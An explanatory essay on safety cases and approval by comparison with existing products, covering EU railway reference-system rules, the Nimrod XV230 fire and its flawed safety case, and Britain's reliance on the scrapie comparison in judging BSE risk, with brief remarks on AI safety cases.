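# Approving AI systems and other products by comparison with existing practice when their failure modes are unknown

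## What a safety case is and what it means to argue from precedent

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The people who build or operate the system usually write it before a major decision, such as whether to put the system into service. Someone else reviews it, and then a regulator or company board decides. The nuclear power and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades, and since 2024 AI developers and governments have taken a serious interest in using them for the most capable AI models.

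Many approvals, with or without a formal safety case, rely on a comparison. The applicant points to a product or practice that people already accept, shows that the new product resembles it, and adds that nobody knows of a way the new product would cause harm. People have reasoned this way about military aircraft, beef, genetically modified crops, hip implants and driverless cars, and now do so about AI models. The comparison is often sound, but it fails when the product has a failure mode that nobody has identified, because the applicant can then truthfully say that nobody knows of one even though the product is dangerous.

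### Claims, arguments and evidence

The usual definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which defines it as a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes this standard in its own plans. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into four components: the scope within which it holds, the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. On their account, a safety case has to be about an outcome, so a developer that shows only that it followed a design standard or ran the best available tests has not yet made one. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until someone gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

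Engineers commonly lay out a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a school wants to borrow a folding stage for its choir. The top claim is that the stage is safe for forty children singing in rows, indoors, on one evening. Smaller claims support it, for instance that the stage will carry the load and that nobody will fall off the back. The evidence on load is the maker's plate, which gives a limit of 4,500 kilograms, and a list of the children's weights, which total about 1,400 kilograms. The argument explains why this evidence supports the claim about load. The limit is more than three times the load, and it applies to people who stand still and spread out, as a choir does. If the school had planned a dance, the same evidence would have supported a much weaker conclusion.

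People sometimes leave out the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework for AI systems in which evidence is given for the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument connects the two.

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, companies had traditionally assured safety by following design rules. Buhl and colleagues write that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question that approach because it did not push a company to examine the safety of its own system as a whole. Safety cases developed as the alternative and later spread to defence, aerospace, healthcare, high-rise buildings and self-driving cars.

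Safety cases are widely used, and Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective but that there is little empirical evidence either way. They also cite critics who think safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write or review. Safety engineers call a bad safety case "paper safety", meaning a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone involved already wanted to conclude.

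### Hazards, failure modes and harm mechanisms

Hazards, failure modes and harm mechanisms are easy to confuse. EU railway law defines a hazard as "a condition that could lead to an accident". On the school stage, the hazard is that children stand a metre above a hard floor. A failure mode is a particular way the system can go wrong, such as a lock slipping on one of the legs. The harm mechanism is the whole causal path from the product to the injury. For example, stamping shakes the lock loose, the leg folds, the platform tips, and a child falls and breaks a wrist.

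A person can know the hazard, the failure mode or the cause without knowing the others. A parent may recognize the hazard but be unable to name a failure mode. An engineer may know that locks of this type slip without knowing why.

What people know about a mechanism also varies, which matters for approvals. Sometimes they know the mechanism and control it, as when the caretaker has seen the locks slip and puts a steel pin through each one. Sometimes they suspect a mechanism but have not measured it. For example, a teacher has felt the stage sway when the choir claps, but nobody has worked out what the swaying does to the locks. And sometimes nobody can name any way the stage would hurt a child.

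An empty list of mechanisms looks reassuring whether a competent inspector spent a day trying and failing to make the stage collapse or nobody looked. AISI makes this point about red teams, groups whose job is to attack a system's safeguards. A red team's failure to break anything is evidence of safety, but trusting it requires a separate, positive argument that the search was reliable, for example that the team was capable and had good reason to try hard. Feakins and colleagues similarly complain that much of the writing on AI safety cases treats a system as safe because the developer cannot find issues with it at the point of deployment. They reply that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the case.

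An uncharacterised failure mode is a way of going wrong that nobody has identified, or whose cause, likelihood or effects nobody can yet describe. The swaying stage has one, and the stage that worries nobody may have one too.

### The argument from precedent

Now suppose the head teacher skips the arithmetic and observes that a school across town put its choir on a similar stage all last year and nothing happened. This is an argument from precedent. The stage across town is the reference, meaning the accepted product, practice or record with which somebody compares the new product. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

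1. The reference is safe.
2. The new product resembles the reference in the respects that matter.
3. The differences between them add no serious risk.
4. The conditions of use are the same.

If all four hold, the new stage is acceptable too. This reasoning is stronger than it may seem, because a year of concerts exposes a stage to whatever can go wrong under a choir, including failures nobody has thought of, while an analyst working from a list of failure modes can check only the list. So where the two stages really are alike, the old one's record offers some protection against unknown failure modes in the new one, which analysis alone cannot easily provide.

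Precedent supports a safety claim only as far as the new case resembles the old one. Suppose the borrowed stage has plastic leg locks and the stage across town has steel ones. A year of concerts on steel locks gives no information about plastic, so the school still needs some reason to believe that the plastic adds no serious risk. It could get one by loading the locks until they break. It is easier to ask around, hear that nobody knows of a way plastic locks would fail, and write "no added risk" in the file, but that treats a fact about what people know as a fact about plastic. In an argument from precedent, "no known harm mechanism" takes the place of the third premise in this way when the reference has no relevant track record.

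Not knowing the mechanisms of failure also weakens the claim of resemblance, though less visibly. Only someone who knows how stages collapse can say that the locks affect safety and the colour does not. If nobody has identified the real mechanism, the school may correctly find that the features it compares match, yet miss the ones that affect safety.

The most familiar kind of reference is an older product, as when a manufacturer compares a new hip implant with an earlier one. The reference can also be a natural or human practice, such as a conventional crop for a genetically modified one or a human driver for a driverless car. Or it can be the product's own service record, as when an operator argues that an aircraft is safe because it has flown for decades. The operator is then comparing the aircraft with itself, so the main questions are about what has changed in the meantime, such as wear,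 modifications and new kinds of mission.

### When European railways may rely on comparison

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which has applied since May 2015, shows how a regulator can set the terms for accepting a comparison. It covers significant technical, operational or organisational changes to a railway. The company that wants to make the change, called the proposer, must look for all reasonably foreseeable hazards and show that the risk from them is acceptable. It can show this by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing its system with a reference system, or by estimating the risk explicitly. An independent assessment body reviews the work but may not dictate which method the proposer uses.

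In Annex I the European Commission (2013) sets conditions for the use of a reference system, and they match the four premises closely.

| Premise | What the proposer has to show |
|---|---|
| The reference is safe | It has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval in the country where the change is to happen |
| The new system resembles it | The two have similar functions and interfaces |
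| The differences add no serious risk | Where the new system deviates, it still reaches at least the same level of safety; if the proposer cannot show this, it must find additional safety measures |
| The conditions of use are the same | Operational conditions and environmental conditions are both similar |

The words "would still qualify" exclude an old design that was approved under looser standards and is still in use. A successful comparison lets the proposer treat as acceptable only the risks from hazards that the reference system covers. The proposer has to deal with any other hazard separately.

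*Collection of examples of risk assessments and of some possible tools* (2022), published by ERA, the EU's railway agency, comments on the previous version of the regulation. Its example of a hazard discovered only late in a project is that certain paints could give off toxic gases in a fire. Suppose a new carriage is identical to one already in service except that it uses such a paint. The proposer can use the existing carriage as the reference for doors, brakes and couplings. For the paint, the proposer has to demonstrate that passengers are at least as safe as before. It can do this by comparison with another carriage that has the same paint, by applying a code of practice on fire safety, or by explicitly estimating how often fires occur and how badly the fumes would injure people. If none of these succeeds, it must add protection. On a plain reading of the rule, a proposer who reports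 only that nobody knows of any harm from the paint has not met the requirement.

Proposers understandably prefer comparison. ERA notes that an existing system already has field experience behind it, whereas an explicit estimate depends on expert judgement and assumptions that operation can confirm only after some time. Comparison also means that a company never has to state how much risk it considers acceptable. A flowchart in ERA's *Guide for the application of the CSM Regulation* (2022) marks the acceptance criteria for codes of practice and reference systems as implicit, while those for explicit estimation have to be stated.

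The rule is stricter about deviations that the proposer has found than about those it has missed. A proposer who relies on a reference system may limit its search for hazards to checking that the reference is relevant and identifying deviations from it. Even the full search covers only reasonably foreseeable hazards. If nobody on the team thinks of fumes, they may record the new paint as just a change of colour. The Commission did guard against a related danger, a long series of small changes that are each too minor to assess. When a company judges whether a change is significant, it should count all safety-related changes to the same part of the railway since the last full assessment.

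Britain kept the rule after leaving the EU, although an updated regulation is expected, according to an April 2026 notice on RSSB's *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment*, a handbook for the British rail industry. On the meaning of "proven in use", the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, considers service history alone unlikely to prove that the reference is safe for technical systems that must fail extremely rarely. The target for an electronic function whose failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident is at most one failure in a billion operating hours.

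A thousand units running twenty hours a day accumulate 7.3 million hours a year, so a fleet that just met the target would have one such failure in about 137 years. A design ten times worse would have one in about fourteen years, and if failures occur at a constant rate, it would have a nearly even chance of getting through its first ten years without one. Ten years without such a failure is therefore weak evidence that a design is good. ORR asks proposers to monitor the reference system's actual failure rate and also to confirm that its designers applied sound engineering principles. The new system must then meet the same safety requirements as the old one, including any redundancy in its architecture.

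## The Nimrod aircraft, judged safe because it had flown for thirty years

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, developed from the De Havilland Comet, that entered service with the Royal Air Force in 1969. Between 2001 and 2005 the Ministry of Defence and its contractors drew up a safety case for it. The standard of comparison was the Nimrod's own record of thirty years in the air, which many of the people involved thought had already shown that it was safe. On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all fourteen people on board. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

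According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230* (2025), the aircraft was carrying a crew of twelve and two passengers when it took on 22,000 pounds of fuel (about ten tonnes) from a tanker in mid-air. About ninety seconds later, the crew received almost simultaneous warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke in the elevator bay. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) said that within two minutes the camera operator saw flames behind the starboard engines and the pilots turned towards Kandahar. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw XV230 explode at about 3,000 feet. The crew had no chance of controlling the fire, because it was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic suppression system.

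### How the fire started

An RAF Board of Inquiry spent seven months on the physical cause. The executive summary of the Review, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains that enemy forces near the crash site cut the examination short and that most of the wreckage later disappeared. The Board had photographs and recovered recording equipment to work from. It concluded that fuel had collected in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment that should contain no fuel, and had ignited on a hot-air duct. Haddon-Cave had no doubt about the duct. On the fuel he was less certain, but he thought that it had most likely overflowed during refuelling, in this sequence:

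1. The tanker fills XV230's tanks, and a relief valve on the No. 1 tank, known as the blow-off valve, opens and releases fuel outside the aircraft.
2. The fuel runs back along the outside of the fuselage, and some of it gets in again through joints and seals.
3. It collects in the dry bay, just behind the valve.
4. It touches the duct, which is at about 400 degrees, and catches fire.

Three design changes made this sequence possible. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct, which carries hot air from a running engine to start another. In about 1979 British Aerospace added an extra air-conditioning unit, the supplementary conditioning pack, and fed it from the same duct, so the duct was now routinely hot in flight as well. In about 1989 it fitted permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling, after which a tank could overflow in flight just ahead of a hot pipe.

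In its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the MOD set up after the Review, judges it "at least as likely as not" that no part of the aircraft failed: the valve opened as its designers intended, and the duct was hot because it was in use. Ground crews had maintained the aircraft correctly, and the aircrew flew it correctly. An engineer who only asks how each part could break will not find an accident of this kind. Someone has to examine how the systems in and around each compartment could affect one another, which engineers call a zonal hazard analysis. AAPWG, a British military working group on ageing aircraft, advises that an aircraft is likely to need a complete one after modification or long service.

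The danger was partly known, however. The people who wrote the safety case had listed a fire hazard from the duct, numbered H73, but had missed the route by which fuel from the blow-off valve could reach the duct.

### How the safety case was made

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work. The MOD's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the fleet, carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. During this work, regulations of September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft.

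BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the Review. H73 was both. Many of the open hazards had only a vague recommendation that somebody should do further work. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open. The project team could have found out by reading the reports carefully, but it did not, and QinetiQ had not read any of them. The project team and QinetiQ both signed the work off. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

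Several statements in the safety case were simply false. The Military Aviation Authority goes through them in its manual:

| Claim in the safety case | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Fire detection and suppression equipment protects the zone | The zone had neither |
| The cross-feed duct is in use only while the engines start | It was routinely in use throughout flight |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the hot-air ducts cooler than the air inside | Some parts had no insulation, and elsewhere it had gaps or was in poor condition |
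| A fuel coupling (a joint between pipes) leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight |

Someone without engineering training could have checked the last row. According to a column published by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, 49 Nimrods were ever built. If all 49 had flown day and night for a year, they would have logged about 430,000 hours. At that rate of flying, the figure in the safety case, if read as a rate per aircraft, would mean about one leak somewhere in the fleet every two years. The crews could have corrected the second row, since they used the air conditioning on every long flight. But nobody had involved them properly, and the operators at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, did not even know that the safety case existed.

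Haddon-Cave's explanation is that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. They thought they were documenting something they already knew. Someone who believes that would naturally see an unclassified hazard as unfinished paperwork and mark it "Tolerable" to complete it. The assumption also explains why three organisations, each with its own reasons to be careful, all accepted the same gap.

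Overwork may also explain some of it. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's Review, describes a project team under heavy pressure to deliver savings and reorganisation while it supported operations in Afghanistan and Iraq. The two explanations are consistent, because a team short of time will neglect the work it thinks unnecessary.

### What thirty years of flying could show

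A service record is evidence about an aircraft in the condition it was in and on the missions it flew at the time. Little of the Nimrod's thirty years of flying was evidence about the risk of this fire. The permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, so by 2005 the Nimrod had flown in its final configuration for about sixteen years. The figure is twenty-three years if counted from 1982, when, according to SPE, the RAF first gave the aircraft refuelling equipment for the Falklands War. Even these figures overstate the relevant experience, because the hazard arose only when a Nimrod refuelled in the air, a tank overflowed and the duct was hot. Patrols without refuelling gave no information about that hazard.

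Conditions had also changed. Haddon-Cave notes that the RAF used the fleet much more heavily from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The aircraft were also ageing, and the MOD kept them flying longer than planned because their replacement was late. Insulation wears and seals age, so XV230 was physically different in 2006 from what it had been in 1979, even where nobody had modified it. Haddon-Cave adds that old aircraft may embody design standards that would no longer be acceptable. Under the European railway rules, that would disqualify a system from being used as a reference. According to Army Technology, George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw".

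The fleet had also had accidents during its thirty years. The Military Aviation Authority lists three earlier losses: one after bird strikes, one after a stall at low height, and one in which the crew ditched because they could not suppress a fire fed by a punctured fuel tank. None had the same cause as the loss of XV230. It was true that no Nimrod had burned in this way before, but that is a much narrower claim than that the Nimrod was safe.

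Besides the number of crashes, the record contained a good deal about leaks, overflows and ducts. Fuel leaks were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and people got used to them. Haddon-Cave calls this "the normalization of deviance", meaning that a fault comes to seem acceptable when it keeps happening without serious consequences. According to FlightGlobal, the Board of Inquiry found that the MOD had failed for around two decades to fully recognise the risk from leaks. Each leak without a fire could be taken as a sign that leaks were harmless, but it had still released fuel inside an aircraft with a hot duct. Nobody monitored the trend in leaks or analysed the history of duct failures.

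The Military Aviation Authority says earlier service had also shown that the blow-off valve could expel fuel during air-to-air refuelling and that this fuel could get back into the fuselage further aft. People may have seen fuel dripping from the bomb bay after several sorties before the accident. This comes from a passage about the Board's report, quoted in a post by EdSet100 (2008) in *Nimrod Information*, a thread on a pilots' forum. The post is weak evidence for what the Board wrote, but the detail is consistent with the Authority's account.

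Then in November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, the duct to the supplementary conditioning pack ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The Review says this should have been a "wake up call". What appears to be the official incident report, posted by Tappers Dad in *Nimrod Information*, notes that neither the ruptured duct nor the cross-feed duct where it passed through the bomb bay had a system to warn of hot-air leaks. It also cautions operators of ageing aircraft that parts may fail in places nobody has been inspecting. So by the end of 2004 the RAF had evidence that fuel could get into the fuselage and that the hot-air system was deteriorating, and the safety case should have considered the two together.

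An RAF team that reviewed the Nimrod's airworthiness in 1998 had given a more general warning. It reported low manning, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and the demands of keeping an old aircraft flying. Notes of a meeting two months later describe these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". The team did not identify the fire hazard, so its report could not have prevented the accident by itself, but it did give the MOD a reason not to assume that the next ten years of flying would be like the previous thirty.

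### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them. The largest was to create an independent authority for military airworthiness. He also wanted the MOD to write its own safety cases instead of routinely paying consultants, and to rename them "Risk Cases". He thought the writers of existing safety cases tended to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why hazards might make it unsafe, and he called the results self-fulfilling prophecies. He also criticised "archaeological" safety cases for old aircraft, in which the writers searched decades-old design papers and ignored the aircraft's present condition.

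His six principles for a Risk Case are that it should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". The call for accessibility was aimed at the Nimrod safety case, which was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

The Military Aviation Authority's manual still uses "safety case" rather than the new name. It makes the operator responsible for identifying and managing risks. But it also acknowledges that safety cases for military aircraft too often remained collections of evidence, with no coherent argument connecting it to the claim of safety. Other industries have taken up the Review's criticisms. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, reprints the Review's list of shortcomings as an appendix to its guidance on safety cases.

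### Disagreement with the Review

The coroner who held the inquest differed from Haddon-Cave on the likely source of the fuel. He also recommended that the MOD ground the fleet until it had made certain repairs, and said that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave rejected all three points. He thought that the coroner's finding on the fuel did not fit the evidence, that the call to ground the fleet misread the British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable, and that the problems lay in structure, culture and procedure rather than indifference. With the wreckage gone, nobody can now prove where the fuel came from. A leak from a coupling would mean that a part had broken, whereas an overflow would not. This makes little difference to the judgement on the safety case, because it was wrong about the couplings and did not mention the valve.

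The website *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings* argues that Haddon-Cave blamed the wrong people. He criticised General Sir Sam Cowan, who ran defence logistics from 1999 to 2002, for savings of 20%. According to the site, those savings had little or no effect on airworthiness, whereas the airworthiness budget had been cut by 28% three times in a row from 1991. If each cut applied to what remained after the previous one, the budget fell to about 37% of its starting level. A campaigner runs the site, so its figures need independent confirmation. If they are right, the RAF was already managing airworthiness on much less money for much of the period that people later cited as proof of safety.

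The Review's most important claim is that a safety case drawn up with proper skill, care and attention would have saved XV230. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites this as support for the method when used effectively, and names the engineer Nancy Leveson as probably the method's best-known critic. Nobody can test the claim, but it is more convincing for the duct, which was already on the hazard list as H73, than for the overflow, which the writers of the safety case had missed. However, an adequate answer to H73 would have dealt with the source of ignition, making it much less important how the fuel got into the bay.

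## British beef and the comparison of BSE with scrapie

People judged the Nimrod by its own record, but when BSE appeared in British cattle in the 1980s, the government judged the danger to people who ate beef by the record of scrapie, a different disease that affects sheep. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for two centuries with no known harm. In February 1989 an expert committee relied largely on this comparison when it concluded that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health. The conclusion was wrong, and 178 people in the United Kingdom have since died of the human form of BSE.

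### The two diseases

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), popularly called "mad cow disease", is a brain disease of cattle that government vets identified in November 1986. An affected cow becomes nervous, staggers and eventually cannot stand. Under a microscope, its brain is full of tiny holes, like a sponge. Signs usually appear about five years after infection. In the 1980s vets had no test for infection in a live animal, so they could not tell a healthy cow from one that was incubating the disease.

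Scrapie does similar damage to the brains of sheep. Humans get diseases of the same family, including Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), which kills about one person in a million each year, and kuru, which spread in Papua New Guinea among people who ate their dead relatives at funerals. Because of kuru, scientists already knew that a disease of this family could infect humans through food.

Scientists now generally attribute these diseases to prions, misfolded proteins that make normal copies of the same protein misfold. The American neurologist Stanley Prusiner proposed this in 1982, but in 1989 many researchers still expected to find a virus. They knew, however, that ordinary cooking would not destroy the infectious agent.

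According to The Health Foundation, the Ministry of Agriculture had concluded by 1987 that cattle were catching BSE from meat and bone meal, a feed made from animal carcasses. John Wilesmith, a scientist at the ministry, had found the link. He also suggested that the infection had entered the feed from sheep with scrapie, which would mean that BSE was scrapie in cattle. From 18 July 1988 the government banned farmers from giving cattle and sheep feed made from such animals.

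### How the Working Party reasoned

Sir Donald Acheson, the government's chief medical officer, did not hear about BSE until March 1988. The government then appointed four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, to advise on it. *Report of the Working Party on Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy* (Southwood, 1989) set out their findings. The agriculture minister, John MacGregor, summarised them for Parliament, saying that the risk of transmission to humans appeared remote and that BSE was therefore most unlikely to have any implications for human health (Hansard, *HC Deb 10 March 1989 vol 148 cc88-93W*, 1989).

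The Working Party had good evidence for the first of the four premises of an argument from precedent, that the reference was safe. Millions of people had eaten sheep from infected flocks, and CJD was no more common in countries with scrapie than in Australia and New Zealand, which had no scrapie. If scrapie did pass to people, it did so too rarely to detect.

The second premise, that BSE resembled scrapie in the respects that mattered, was an assumption. The two diseases looked alike in the brain, and Wilesmith's theory gave a reason to expect them to behave alike. But the risk to people who ate beef depended on which species the agent could infect, and nobody could determine that by examining brain tissue.

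The scrapie theory gave a reason to doubt the third premise, that the differences added no serious risk. If the theory was right, the agent had just moved from sheep into cattle, which it had not been known to do before. Researchers already knew from laboratory work that such an agent can change when it passes through a new species, and may then infect animals it could not infect before. So even proof that BSE came from scrapie would not have shown that BSE was as harmless to people as scrapie.

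The conditions of use differed too. Drug companies used serum from British cattle to make vaccines and other medicines. Injection bypasses the gut, and with it some protection, so two centuries of eating mutton gave little information about the risk of injecting cattle products.

The Working Party knew that its conclusion was uncertain, and it warned that the implications would be extremely serious if its assessment was wrong. It recommended that the government destroy cattle with signs of BSE, that manufacturers keep certain offal out of baby food, and that doctors watch for changes in CJD.

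### What nobody knew about the species barrier

Biologists speak of a "species barrier" when a disease passes easily within one species but rarely to another. In 1989 they could measure the barrier between two species by experiment, but they could not predict it. Sheep farmers' long experience suggested that the barrier between sheep and humans was high. But in 1980 American researchers had reported that squirrel monkeys could catch scrapie from infected tissue in their food, which showed that primates were not immune in principle.

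Researchers could not ethically test BSE on people, but they could test the comparison with scrapie, most directly by injecting scrapie into calves to see whether they developed BSE. American researchers did this and published the result in 1994. The calves that fell ill did so within about a year and a half, with brain damage that did not look like BSE. If British scientists had started the same experiment in 1987, when the scrapie theory took shape, they could have had a comparable result in 1989. It would not have been direct evidence about humans, but it would have removed much of the reason to expect BSE to behave like scrapie.

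Another method was to inject the agent into several inbred strains of mice. Each strain of scrapie produces its own pattern of incubation times and brain damage in these mice, so the pattern can help identify the strain. Researchers had passed BSE to mice by 1988. Each round of these experiments takes a year or more, so a first comparison with scrapie was feasible by about 1990 or 1991. Tests on primates were slower, because marmosets injected with BSE took about four years to fall ill, and harder to interpret, because marmosets injected with scrapie also fell ill.

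The Working Party therefore could not have had most of these results when it reported, but the ministry could have started some of the work earlier, and secrecy did not help. The Independent reports that the later public inquiry criticised an embargo on information about BSE in the first half of 1987, just after vets had identified it. In *'Too secret...too late'*, Southwood blamed the ministry for starting too late and for being too anxious to keep research in-house.

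### How the caveat disappeared

On 16 February 1989, a week after ministers received the report and before they published it, the government told Parliament that there was "no evidence that the disease can be transmitted to humans" (Hansard). This was literally true, because no one had been ill, or had looked, for long enough to provide such evidence. BSE takes years to incubate, so people who had caught it from beef in 1986 would probably still have seemed healthy.

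In April, Ron Davies, an opposition MP, asked more specifically whether the ministry had assessed the hazard from eating cattle that were incubating BSE but did not yet show signs. These cattle were still being sold for meat. The junior minister, Donald Thompson, replied only that the Southwood report had concluded that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health (Hansard, 4 April 1989). He left out the warning about what would follow if the report was wrong. He also gave a general conclusion when asked about a particular group of animals, for which the Working Party had recommended very little.

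MacGregor was more careful on 13 June 1989. According to Hansard, he said that the Working Party "regarded" the risk as remote, and he described further action as "a matter of extreme prudence". This wording made clear that he was going beyond the scientific advice, but it also made the precaution sound almost unnecessary, which did not help anyone who later had to persuade slaughterhouses to take it seriously.

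In 1999 Southwood admitted to the inquiry that his committee's report to ministers had played down the possible threat from vaccines, according to Farmers Weekly's *Health Dept played down BSE threat* (1999). The members feared that a stronger warning would make people refuse vaccination and cause unnecessary deaths. In July 1989 Southwood wrote privately to David Tyrrell, the virologist who succeeded him as the government's leading adviser on BSE, that he had the danger of injections "very much in mind". Farmers Weekly's *Government adviser saw BSE risk to humans in 1989* reports that companies used cattle serum in medicines until 1991.

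The fear about vaccination was reasonable, since measles and whooping cough were certain dangers and BSE in vaccines was a speculative one. But readers of the report took the word "remote" as an estimate of risk, and had no way to know that the committee had chosen it partly for its effect on the public. The committee could have warned the drug companies and regulators plainly and in private while advising parents to keep vaccinating.

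By May 1990 the government expressed little of the original uncertainty in public. John Gummer, who had replaced MacGregor, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras, and Acheson said that everyone could eat British beef safely.

### The contrary evidence

That month's reassurance came after vets found a spongiform encephalopathy in a Siamese cat from Bristol, the first case recorded in a cat. British cats had presumably eaten meat from sheep with scrapie for as long as British people had, so an argument from two centuries of safe eating would have implied that cats were safe from BSE too. The Siamese's illness was evidence that the argument did not work.

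A single case could have been a coincidence, because vets had rarely examined the brains of dead cats and might have missed earlier cases. But several antelopes in British zoos had already developed similar diseases, the first in 1986. Keith Meldrum, the chief veterinary officer, nevertheless gave Gummer the impression that a connection between the cat and BSE was unlikely. Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* reports that the inquiry later found Meldrum should not have done so. More cats fell ill over the next few years, and FAO, the United Nations food agency, came to regard BSE as the likely source of the disease in cats and zoo animals.

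In September 1990 scientists reported that they had infected a pig by injecting it with BSE. By 1994 the mouse experiments had shown that the agent from cattle, cats and antelopes had the same fingerprint, and that it matched no known strain of scrapie. Each finding alone had a possible harmless explanation. For example, a pig infected by injection would not necessarily catch the disease from its food. Together the findings undermined most of the second premise. Yet the Working Party's view that the risk was remote remained the basis of government policy until March 1996, according to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998).

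Stephen Churchill died in May 1995, aged nineteen, of what doctors first took for ordinary CJD, which mostly affects people in their sixties. Within a year the national CJD surveillance unit in Edinburgh had found ten unusually young patients with a distinctive pattern of brain damage. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban of 1989. Doctors gave the new disease the name variant CJD. Scientists advising the European Commission later accepted that the BSE agent caused it, although they still had no direct evidence of how much infected material it takes to infect a person.

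In a population of about 57 million, 178 deaths are roughly three per million people. The Working Party could correctly call that risk remote for any one person. Its further conclusion that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health does not follow from a remote individual risk when almost the whole population is exposed.

### What the precautions achieved

Ministers took several precautions while telling the public that beef was safe. Besides the feed ban of 1988, they had sick cattle destroyed. In November 1989 they banned from human food the organs thought most likely to carry the agent, including the brain, spinal cord, spleen and intestines. The Working Party had not asked for this ban. In 1990 the government set up the CJD surveillance unit.

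The offal ban probably prevented a good deal of exposure. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (1997) described a model in which nearly a million cattle had caught BSE by the end of 1996, though vets had diagnosed only about 170,000. Most went to slaughter before they showed signs, and about 800,000 infected animals entered the food chain, some 446,000 of them before the offal ban and about 354,000 after it. The ban should have kept the most infectious parts of that later 44% out of food, but in 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed as fit to eat. The number of animals is also only a rough guide to exposure, because an animal early in its incubation carries little of the agent.

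Officials had little information on where the BSE agent collected in cattle, so they based the list of banned organs on what they knew about scrapie. This worked well, because the brain and spinal cord turned out to be the most infectious tissues in cattle too. But scrapie was a poor guide to which other animals could catch BSE.

The feed ban also worked, though slowly and incompletely. Cases of BSE peaked in 1992 and then fell, a delay consistent with the disease's long incubation period. But tens of thousands of cattle born after the ban developed BSE. Meat and bone meal remained legal in pig and poultry feed, which mills made on the same equipment as cattle feed, and traces got into the cattle feed. Experiments reported by FAO later showed that one gram of infected brain was enough to give a cow BSE. According to Times Higher Education, the inquiry thought that Meldrum should have considered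 contamination in the mills.

It is hard to say how many lives these measures saved. Southwood wrote that we may never know whether lax enforcement after 1989 caused even a single death. The deaths that occurred are consistent with infection in the 1980s, before the offal ban. Without the ban, the heaviest exposure would have continued into the years when the cattle epidemic peaked.

### Whether the comparison was reasonable

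In 1997 the government appointed a public inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, which published its sixteen-volume report in October 2000. According to The Health Foundation, the inquiry concluded that the government had not lied, but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake that left the public feeling betrayed. It recommended that governments take reasonable precautions even against unlikely risks, and be open about those risks.

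The Independent reports that the inquiry called Wilesmith's theory that scrapie had made the feed infectious "reasonable, but wrong". He had to explain an outbreak quickly, scrapie was common in British sheep, and his work led to the feed ban, which would have been the right measure whatever the origin of the disease. The same theory then gave what the inquiry called "unwarranted reassurance" about the risk to people. Cattle farmers lost nothing if Wilesmith was wrong about the origin, but the safety of people who ate beef depended heavily on his being right.

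*BSE inquiry out in the open*, an article in The Scientist, is more critical. It points out that neither Southwood nor his three colleagues had active research experience of spongiform diseases, and that ministers responded only to established facts and ignored unproven early warnings. A specialist might well have given more weight to the infected monkeys and to how these agents change between species. Southwood told the inquiry that Sir Derek Andrews, the senior official at the agriculture ministry, had said he hoped the group's recommendations would not increase public spending. Andrews disputed this, and the Working Party did recommend destroying sick cattle, for which the government had to pay compensation.

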